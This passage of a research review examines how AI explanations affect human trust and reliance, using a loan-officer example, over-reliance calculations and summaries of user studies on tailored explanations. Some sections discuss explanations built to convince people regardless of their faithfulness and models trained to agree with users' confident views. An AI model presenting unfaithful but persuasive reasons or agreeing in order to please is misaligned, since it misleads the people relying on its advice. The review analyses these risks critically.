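# How explanations of AI decisions affect human trust, and whether building in people's preferences strengthens it

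## What trust, reliance and explanation mean

Many AI systems advise people instead of deciding for them, and many of these systems give reasons for their advice. The field of explainable AI designs these explanations in the hope that people who can see why a system gave its advice will use that advice more sensibly. Whether they do matters because lenders, hospitals, employers and courts already work with AI advice.

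A loan officer at a bank opens an application and sees that an AI has rated it "high risk" and advised her to refuse it. The screen lists two reasons: the applicant owes a lot relative to his income, and he missed two payments last year. She can refuse the loan or grant it anyway. This is an example of human-in-the-loop decision-making, in which an AI advises or acts and a person corrects it or makes the final decision. Its central promise, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), is that the person will overrule the AI when it is wrong. In practice, people often cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

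The first question in this case is whether the reasons lead the officer to trust the system more, follow it more, or judge its advice better. The second is whether the reasons would help her more if the system built them from her own preferences, for instance by starting with repayment history because she has told it she looks there first.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the act of following advice. The distinction goes back at least to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust makes people more likely to rely on advice, but other factors also affect reliance. An officer with forty files to clear before lunch may follow ratings she doesn't trust. Another may trust the system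 but overrule it because she knows that the applicant's employer is about to close.

A rival definition treats trust as an intention. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) follows this tradition, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. *Trust Us*, which compares the two definitions, combines them in a simple model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives. So the officer's opinion of the system may stay the same while she accepts its recommendation on a small overdraft but not on a mortgage. Defining trust as an attitude is more useful for studying explanations, because researchers can then measure separately whether people follow the system's advice.

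Trustworthiness is how well a system actually serves the people who use it, whatever they believe about it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from perceived trustworthiness, which is based on people's impressions of a system's ability, its benevolence (whether it serves their interests) and its integrity (whether it keeps to the rules). Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

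More trust is therefore not always better. An explanation that raises everyone's trust by the same amount helps people who trusted a good system too little, but harms people who already trusted a poor one too much.

### Following good advice and bad

Measuring reliance requires counting four outcomes, because the AI can be right or wrong and the user can follow or reject it in either case. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the user follows, and under-reliance is the share of its right decisions that the user rejects.

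Suppose the loan officer must grant or refuse each of 100 applications, and the AI recommends the right decision in 80. She works through them without explanations of the AI's recommendations, and an equally able colleague works through the same applications with explanations.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (80 cases)** | Correct decision: 72 without explanations, 78 with | Under-reliance: 8 without, 2 with |
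| **AI wrong (20 cases)** | Over-reliance: 12 without, 17 with | Correct decision: 8 without, 3 with |

Without explanations, the officer agrees with the AI in 84 cases and decides 80 correctly, accepting 72 correct recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones. She accepts the other 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 60%. With explanations, her colleague agrees with the AI in 95 cases, and over-reliance rises to 85%. The colleague accepts six more correct recommendations but misses five more errors, so accuracy rises only to 81%. A bank would call the explanations a success if it tracked agreement, but if it tracked accuracy it would see almost no change and might not learn that its staff now caught only 3 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8.

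Accuracy can also rise a good deal without any improvement in judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues work out what happens to a person who cannot tell good advice from bad and so follows both equally often. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right and *A* the share in which the person follows it, expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who follows half of its advice at random gets 50% of decisions right, while someone who follows 90% of it at random gets 74% right. So whenever an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will tend to seem helpful, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad.

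Real data can show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The advice came from GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked the cars so that it was right in exactly 75% of cases. Averaged over two versions of the display, written reasons raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but the researchers warn against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the most accurate of the four groups scored 66.9%, below the 75% a person would get by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

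### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire in which participants rate statements, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes "I am confident in the system" and "I am wary of the system", but also a statement about whether the system works slowly, which is at most loosely related to trust. Studies also differ in what participants rate. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reworded a standard scale to refer to the explanation ("I can trust this explanation"). A person could agree with that statement and still have a low opinion of the system, so a report that explanations "raised trust" is hard to interpret without knowing whether participants rated the explanation or the system.

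Checking calibration also requires comparing trust ratings with the system's actual performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) did this for an AI that detects skin cancer. A trust score of 5 out of 7 is hard to compare with an accuracy of 85% because they have different units, so the method works best for testing whether trust is higher when performance is better.

Some researchers look for signs of trust that don't rely on self-report, such as heart rate, eye movements or brain activity. These do not always agree with questionnaires. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a self-driving golf cart in which ratings, behaviour and heart rate agreed little. In another study it describes, on automated parking, people spent more time watching the system they reported trusting less.

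Reliance is easier to observe. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But people often agree with an AI by coincidence. If the loan officer had written down her own answers before seeing the advice, 70 of the 100 might already have matched it. If she then switched to the AI's answer in 14 of the other 30 cases, her agreement rate would be 84%, but the AI would have changed her mind in only 14% of all cases, or 47% of those where they first disagreed. This is the switch rate, which studies report either as a share of all cases or as a share of initial disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only initial disagreements and separates right advice from wrong. This version is the most informative because it shows whether people switch when the AI is right and keep their own answer when it is wrong. When the answer is a number,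 researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. If the officer puts the risk of default at 10%, the AI puts it at 30% and she settles on 20%, she has moved half the distance.

Studies now usually ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something close to them, and 20 used this two-step design. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people at work seldom commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and that those who do may stick to it. All these measures are even harder to apply to conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that these conversations often have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects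 anything, and that a user may accept part of an answer and ignore the rest.

Trust questionnaires cannot replace counts of how often people follow the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it.

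### Kinds of explanation, and whether they are true

In 2021 Lai, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed the experiments then available and sorted the explanations that researchers had tried. The main kinds are still in use. For the loan officer they might read as follows:

| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature importance: which parts of the input weighed most | "Debt relative to income counted most, then the missed payments." |
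| Counterfactual: what would have had to differ | "With $10,000 more in income, the applicant would have got the loan." |
| Similar cases | "Of the five past borrowers most like this one, four failed to repay." |
| Decision tree: the path of yes-or-no tests | "Debt above 40% of income? Yes. Missed a payment last year? Yes. High risk." |
| Written reasons | "He already owes a great deal and has struggled to keep up, so another loan looks unsafe." |

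Written reasons have changed the most since that survey. Only a handful of its studies used them, and human experts supplied the text in one of those. Language models can now write them on demand for almost any decision, as GPT-5.1 did for the used cars.

All of these kinds of explanation can be clear and persuasive without being true. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the AI's output. A decision-tree path is faithful if the tree itself made the decision. Other methods only approximate the process. LIME, a widely used way of computing feature importance, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, then reports the simple model's weights, so its faithfulness depends on how good the imitation is. Language models' explanations can be even less faithful, because a model can write a sensible reason that had no part in producing its answer.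 Ibrahim and colleagues report that users are often unaware of this. In some of the experiments that Lai and colleagues surveyed, the researchers had made up both the AI's predictions and its explanations by hand. Such a study can show how people react to an explanation, but there is no underlying process for the explanation to report accurately.

Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. If the system rated the applicant as high risk because it misread his income, a faithful explanation would show the officer the wrong figure, and the officer might notice the error. A smoother but less faithful explanation could leave the figure out.

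### What a system can tailor, and from what information

A tailored explanation is one whose content or form the designers or the system have fitted to a person or group. Designers choose separately what to vary and what information to base the changes on. They can vary the content (which factors appear), the format (a chart or a sentence), the order, or the tone. They can base these changes on the user's stated preferences, feedback on earlier explanations, past choices, or traits such as need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

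A system can use any kind of information about a user to adjust any aspect of how it communicates. Lee and See describe research that matched software's tone to the user's personality. Phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used the user's current state, and set out to test whether explanations help more when the system shows them only while the user's trust is low. These kinds of information also differ in quality. A stated preference may be something a user said once and never acts on, while past choices may reflect a habit the user would not defend.

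An explanation is personalised if it is fitted to one person, using any information about them, and preference-aware if it is built from what one or more users say, choose or mark as relevant. If a loan officer says that repayment history matters most to her and the system then puts it first, the explanation is both. If the bank polls all its loan officers and shows everyone the three factors that most of them picked, the explanation is preference-aware but not personalised. If the system shortens the first officer's explanations because a personality test gave her a low score on need for cognition, they are personalised but not preference-aware. An experiment on the shortened explanations would therefore provide little evidence on whether she benefits from seeing her own decision criteria, meaning the factors she weighs and how heavily.

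Preferences can also conflict with faithfulness. The officer may care most about repayment history when the model gave it almost no weight. A system can change the model to give repayment history more weight, which may also change the advice. It can keep the model and tell her that repayment history hardly mattered. Or it can list repayment history first without stating its weight, which would probably please her most but would give her a false idea of why the AI advised her to refuse.

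## Why an explanation might raise trust, and a tailored one raise it more

Researchers in explainable AI have mostly assumed that people trust what they understand. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions this, arguing that people may also need trust because AI systems are hard to explain.

Reasons could also win over the loan officer in ways other than helping her understand. She might use them to check the advice, or take their presence alone as a sign that the system is competent. She might find that they match her own thinking, or accept the system because she had a say in it. Whether she reads them closely may depend on the effort required. All five accounts could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, especially about what happens when the AI is wrong, so experiments can help to separate them.

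### Reasons as evidence

The most hopeful account is that an explanation gives people evidence. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, the user must either believe it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the path runs through a wall. If it does, the maze may still have a way out, but she knows she should look for one herself.

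If this account is right, explanations should help where they let people check the AI's answer and do little elsewhere. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published experiments and looked at whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five tasks where explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance.

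Lending is more like the 24. An officer who learns that debt counted most knows how the model reached its rating, but not whether this applicant will repay. She can still verify part of the rating if the explanation includes the applicant's income, which she can compare with his payslip. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions. That is convincing for the maze, where a valid path proves the answer however the AI found it, but less convincing for the loan, where only a faithful explanation would reliably reveal that the AI had misread the applicant's income.

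In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning explanations like LIME's, which come from a simple imitation of a complex model. They argue that if the imitation were perfect, we would understand the complex model, so the explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would instead have experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes. A bank that did this could tell its officers how often "high risk" ratings had proved correct. That would give the officers a good reason to rely on the system in general, but it wouldn't show them which ratings are wrong.

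### Reasons as a signal of competence

Competent people can usually explain themselves, so the officer may assume that a system that gives reasons is competent, without using the reasons themselves as evidence. Fok and Weld point to experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of its quality. *Adjust for Trust* adds that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic.

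A good way to test whether the information in an explanation raises trust is to give an explanation with no content. The psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz wrote about such "placebic" information in 1978, and researchers have since applied the idea to intelligent systems. A placebic explanation for the loan officer might read, "This applicant is high risk because our analysis of his file found a high level of risk." If she trusts the rating more with this explanation than with none, the information in the reasons can't be the cause. The signal account also predicts that reasons will make people accept advice more often whether it is right or wrong, which would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

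### When checking is worth the effort

People may decide how closely to read an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people choose among following the AI, doing the task alone and checking the AI's answer. They note that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss, because a mistake would be too serious.

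Suppose, as a made-up example, that the officer considers a wrong decision as bad as losing 40 minutes of work. Following the AI without checking takes no time and gives the right answer in 80% of cases. Checking its explanation raises that to 95%, which is worth six minutes to her (15% of 40). Deciding alone gives the right answer in 90% of cases, but it takes 15 minutes and the improvement over following the AI is worth only four. She will therefore check the explanation if that takes two minutes, but follow the AI without checking if it takes ten. Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch.

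Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, checking the AI's written reasons can take about as much effort as reading the passage. Their five maze experiments supported their predictions that explanations would reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks, and that over-reliance would fall when explanations were easier to check or right answers paid more. On this account, the purpose of tailoring is to make checking easier by putting the useful information where the user will find it.

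### Reasons that match the user's own

People may also judge an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of how people interpret an AI that labels pictures. The explanation is a map that highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI. For a picture *x*, a map *e* and a possible label *c*, the model is

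*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*).

The last term is the probability, in the user's view before seeing the map, that the AI had chosen label *c*. Yang and colleagues assume she first expects the AI to classify the picture as she does. The middle term is high when the map resembles the one she would have drawn to justify that label, and it falls exponentially as the two maps become less similar.

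The researchers tested the model on 89 pictures, 59 of which the AI had mislabelled. Some participants guessed which of two labels the AI had chosen, with or without the map. Others outlined the parts of each picture they considered important for a label. The model's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the guesses of people who saw the maps. Matching is a reasonable way to work out what an AI has done, but this experiment did not test whether a match also makes people think the AI is right.

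Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, came closer to testing that in a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw an algorithm's rating of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of six job centres, they also saw the six factors that had contributed most to the algorithm's rating. The researchers used the counsellors' assessments to infer the seven factors that mattered most to them, such as the jobseeker's age and whether they received a social integration subsidy.

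Wan and colleagues then compared cases in which the algorithm's top six included at least four of these factors with cases in which it included none. Showing explanations raised confidence in the first set by 0.28 points relative to the second. The effect shrank to 0.03 points when the second set also included cases with one or two matching factors. With only three centres in each group, differences between centres may explain part of the result, though the researchers argue that this is unlikely because the effect was larger when the two sets differed more in how many factors matched.

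This boost in confidence can make decisions unfair even when the predictions are sound. Wan and colleagues imagine two job candidates with the same predicted performance. One prediction is explained by a PhD, the other by a certificate from the online course provider Coursera. A manager who already believes in PhDs will feel surer about the first candidate and may hire that person for that reason alone.

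### Having a say

Some people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms outperform them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists a lack of perceived control among the main causes of this aversion. If control matters, people should accept a system more readily when they can influence it, even if they don't understand it any better.

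*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of controlling a model's predictions and understanding them in an experiment with 280 people. Participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. One group could either use a model's predictions unchanged or make their own. A second group had the same choice but could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely. About half the participants also saw charts of how the weather, the time and other factors affected the model's predictions.

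The option to adjust predictions made people significantly more likely to choose the model. The charts had a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance. But only the 180 people in the first two groups had to choose, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the charts.

If this account is right, asking the officer which factors matter to her should make her more receptive even if the system ignores her answer and shows the standard explanation. Without a group treated this way in an experiment, researchers can't tell whether people like the tailored explanation or simply like being asked.

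### The case for selecting reasons

One argument for tailoring starts from how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

They are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, beetles and other arthropods in pictures. To explain why it chose "spider" over "beetle", the program need only mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. Likewise, if the loan officer wonders why this applicant is high risk when yesterday's, who owes the same amount, was not, the answer may be the missed payments. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that not all philosophers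 accept that every explanation has this form. Contrasts are still useful, though, because they are simpler to produce than a full account of the model.

Explanations are selective, in that people name one or two causes out of many. Faulty seals are a good explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but oxygen in the atmosphere is not, because it is present at every launch. Explanations are also social, in that people choose reasons with a listener in mind. Miller describes an experiment in which participants explained why a man called George had assaulted someone, and adapted their explanations to include what they thought the listener didn't know.

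In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew on Miller to argue that AI explanations should also be selective, whereas common methods show whatever weighed most in the model, regardless of who is reading. They proposed asking people to mark which reasons are relevant in a few examples, then using their answers to predict which reasons to emphasise in new cases.

But selecting reasons to suit an audience can mean opposite things. Lai and colleagues describe selecting for relevance, which emphasises reasons the recipient already considers important, and selecting for abnormality, which emphasises surprising ones. Suppose the model gave some weight to the applicant's postcode, which the officer never considers. Selecting for relevance would play the postcode down, while selecting for abnormality would put it first.

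According to Miller's review, people tell listeners what they don't know, but listeners more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. Some work on robots focuses on what the listener doesn't know. In what *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls model reconciliation, the robot's explanations address differences between how it plans and how the person believes it plans. Explanations built from users' preferences are usually selected for relevance, so they are more likely to confirm a user's view than to correct it.

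There is also a serious objection to copying human explanations. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely explain themselves to help others find their mistakes, which is what the officer needs from the AI. Miller even suggests that if a system is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) describes a similar conflict in medical apps. The apps' explanations are meant to win enough trust that patients follow the advice on where to seek care, which eases the burden on health services, but patients want to know what is causing their symptoms.

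The objection is a reason to choose the goal of selection carefully, but it doesn't rule selection out. A designer could emphasise whatever would best help the officer spot an error, even if human explainers seldom do so. The designer could also grey out the less relevant reasons instead of removing them, as Lai and colleagues did, which would leave the postcode visible to the officer.

### Convincing people at the right times

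A simple calculation shows what tailoring must achieve. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and its reasons convince the officer in 70% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. She is then convinced in 62% of all cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is right when she is convinced is

(0.8 × 0.7) / 0.62 ≈ 90%.

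So if the AI's reasons convince her, the chance that it is right rises from 80% to 90%. The table compares this with two possible effects of tailoring. The last column assumes that she has two options, follows the AI when its reasons convince her, and chooses the other option when they don't.

| Explanation | Convinced when AI is right | Convinced when AI is wrong | Convinced overall | Chance AI is right when she is convinced | Her accuracy |
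|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 30% | 62% | 90% | 70% |
| Tailored, more convincing in every case | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| Tailored, more convincing only when AI is right | 90% | 20% | 76% | 95% | 88% |

If tailoring makes the reasons equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, the officer is convinced far more often, but the AI has an 80% chance of being right whether or not she is convinced. Her over-reliance rises from 30% to 90%. Her accuracy still rises from 70% to 74% because she follows more advice from an AI that is usually right, which is the reason Schoeffer and colleagues gave.

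Tailoring therefore improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how often explanations convince people when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Explanations that are easier to check should widen this gap. A stronger signal of competence or a greater sense of control would probably make explanations more convincing in both cases. The effect of matching the officer's criteria depends on how good those criteria are. If she and the AI both put too much weight on repayment history, a matching explanation will be most convincing in the cases where both are wrong.

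### Agreeing with people or adding to what they know

A similar tension affects the advice itself. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the AI when she feels confident and sometimes follows it when she is unsure. In this model, she follows the AI when unsure at the same rate as it agrees with her when she is confident. If it contradicts her in 30% of the cases where she is confident, she follows it in only 70% of the cases where she is unsure.

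Suppose that when the officer is unsure, she is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in 70% of these cases, she gets 81% of them right. If the bank could retrain the AI to agree with her in 95% of her confident cases without changing anything else, her accuracy in the unsure cases would rise to about 89%. But if the retraining also cut the AI's accuracy in the unsure cases to 75%, her accuracy there would be only about 74%, lower than before the retraining.

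Amin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a single model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people and helping them where they are weak. When the two goals conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy more in the cases where people need help, and the loss per unit of agreement grows without limit as the model approaches its maximum possible agreement.

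Their solution is to train one model for each goal and choose between them case by case. On an image task built from data on people's accuracy and confidence, this raised the accuracy of the person and AI together by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. But the system mostly agrees with people when they are confident, so it seldom challenges their confident mistakes. This does not lower accuracy in the model, where people ignore the AI in those cases anyway. A real loan officer might listen, though, and if she learned that the AI had been trained to agree with her, she would have less reason to trust its agreement.

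The model covers recommendations, not explanations, but a designer who tailors explanations faces much the same choice. Always leading with repayment history may earn the officer's trust, but pointing out the postcode may better help her notice when the rating is wrong.

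## Experiments that add an explanation to a model's prediction

The most direct way to test these accounts is to give two groups of people the same predictions and show only one group the reasons. That group should reject more of the AI's errors if reasons work as evidence, but accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, if reasons mainly make the AI seem competent. Most of these experiments use a conventional model, which outputs only a label or a number, and explain its predictions with feature importance.

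### Early results

Many researchers hoped that people could tell from feature importance when a model was unsure, because no feature would then stand out. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this by asking people whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave 40 answers and could switch to the model's answer whenever they disagreed with it. The model was right 75% of the time, compared with 63% for people on their own.

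One group also saw how much each of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, raised or lowered the prediction. Both this group and a group that saw no explanation switched about as often when the model was unsure as when it was confident. A third group, which saw the model's confidence score instead, switched more often when the score was high. But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from explanations.

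Even the confidence scores did not make decisions more accurate. People also struggled with the cases in which the model was unsure, so those who rejected a doubtful prediction often had no better answer.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deception, although explanations raised accuracy in that experiment. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more would have improved their results.

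The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. But a path through a maze is unusually easy to check, and more recent experiments have mostly used decisions closer to the loan officer's.

### Whether people catch more errors

The loan officer could catch a misread income by comparing the explanation with a payslip. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people a similar chance to catch errors. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an algorithm's score from 0 to 100 for each applicant's suitability, and gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, judging by the ratings of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants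 also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade, had affected the score.

The researchers designed the charts for the wrong scores so that a careful reader could spot the problem. In one chart, English skills counted against an applicant whose CV said they were fluent. Participants could partly detect the errors, since their ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points on average when it was wrong and 15 when it was right. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = 0.003). The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

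Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and this was an exploratory analysis. Some of its reported p-values are too small for their test statistics, although the key interaction between explanations and accuracy is still significant when recalculated (p ≈ 0.007). The researchers suggest that simply having an explanation may have convinced people. But that would not easily explain why the charts had no effect on accurate scores, which participants also adjusted. Perhaps the charts gave people specific reasons to doubt applicants they would otherwise have rated well.

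In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect, if any. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answers. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers distorted some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. For 102 participants, they added explanations made with SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

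On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 cases and from wrong to right in 0.6, so the AI's advice made them slightly less accurate. Based on the published correlations, people given explanations made about 0.29 more harmful switches each and 0.08 more helpful ones than people without them. They also rated the AI's competence about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. All three differences could easily be due to chance.

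Matschak and colleagues still conclude that explanations can encourage over-reliance, but their evidence comes from how transparent participants thought the AI was. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not assign these impressions, so someone who generally likes AI might rate it highly on all three and follow it more, whatever the explanation.

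### Reported trust and reliance

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, measured both trust and reliance, and also varied when people saw the advice. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and predict which students would drop out. Each participant judged 15 students with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. About half saw the AI's answer immediately, and the rest had to give their own first. In each group, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's answer, highlighted in a table of information about the student.

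Explanations did not change reported trust overall, but their effect depended on the order of events. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer shown immediately** | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| **Own answer first** | 3.20 | 3.34 |

These differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the interaction was significant (p < 0.01). A researcher who tested only one of the two workflows might have concluded that explanations raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which one they tested. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a student may have trusted the AI more when its reasons confirmed their own.

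Reported trust was only weakly related to reliance. Its correlation with both the agreement rate and the switch rate was 0.25, so trust ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. Measurement error may partly explain the weak correlations, because 15 decisions give only a rough idea of how readily someone follows advice.

But different factors affected trust and reliance. People who had to answer first had about 58% higher odds of accepting the AI's wrong advice, but did not report more trust overall. People who said they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not follow the AI more. Explanations had no significant effect on agreement or over-reliance. In the hiring experiment, charts also drew people towards wrong scores without raising reported trust, though they made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

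Confidence can also rise without any improvement in decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them the AI's answer, then an explanation. Half of the explanations came from a language model. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

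Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's reduced over-reliance more than giving them an explanation did. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often. Surprisingly, Spillner and colleagues found the reverse on over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the task. This makes answer-first experiments harder to apply to workplaces, where, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people seldom commit to an answer first.

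The explanations in this experiment were also one-sided. The researchers chose the AI's answers in advance, then picked the facts that best fitted each one, whether it was right or wrong. Participants therefore always saw a case for the AI's answer, but no sign of how strong the case against it was.

### Feature importance and counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations can use a single value or a range. A point counterfactual for a house might read, "If this house had 20 square metres less living space, the model would have valued it €50,000 lower." An interval counterfactual gives a range for the living space instead, such as "between 80 and 92 square metres". The range shows that the lower valuation doesn't depend on one exact figure, which may give people a better idea of how the model behaves.

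Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two forms with feature importance and with no explanation. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to only one of these conditions. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 Dutch houses using a model's predictions, and learned the true price after each estimate. For the next 20 houses, they estimated the price and guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model, and a better score on these houses improved their chances of winning a £50 gift card.

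In the first part, people who saw interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. The other two groups did not, but the improvement was similar for intervals (0.164 on the study's standardised scale) and points (0.123), and was 0.097 for feature importance. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. The results therefore support intervals over no explanation, but they don't establish Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are better than the other two kinds.

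The smaller errors may have come from participants staying closer to the model's predictions, which tended to be more accurate than their own, rather than from better judgement. In the second part, where participants saw no predictions, no group was significantly better than the others at estimating prices or at guessing what the model would predict.

In the last part, people who had seen intervals left the estimate to the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. The estimated odds of doing so were about 54 times as high for a given person, which is so large that it is safer to take the result as evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, the effect disappeared, and every group chose the model more than half the time.

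Röber and colleagues call this choice "demonstrated trust", but participants made it before seeing the model's prediction. It shows a general willingness to hand over the task, which was sensible given the model's accuracy. It gives little evidence of whether they could recognise a bad prediction, as a loan officer who sees each rating before deciding would need to.

### How closely people read explanations

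Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) compared explanation formats in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants had hardly looked at the explanations. The 283 participants did the same student task, and all answered before seeing the AI's advice. Each saw either no explanation or feature importance, shown as highlighting in the table of student data, a bar chart or a written description. Two of these four groups are probably the same people as the answer-first groups in the 2026 paper, so the two sets of results are not independent.

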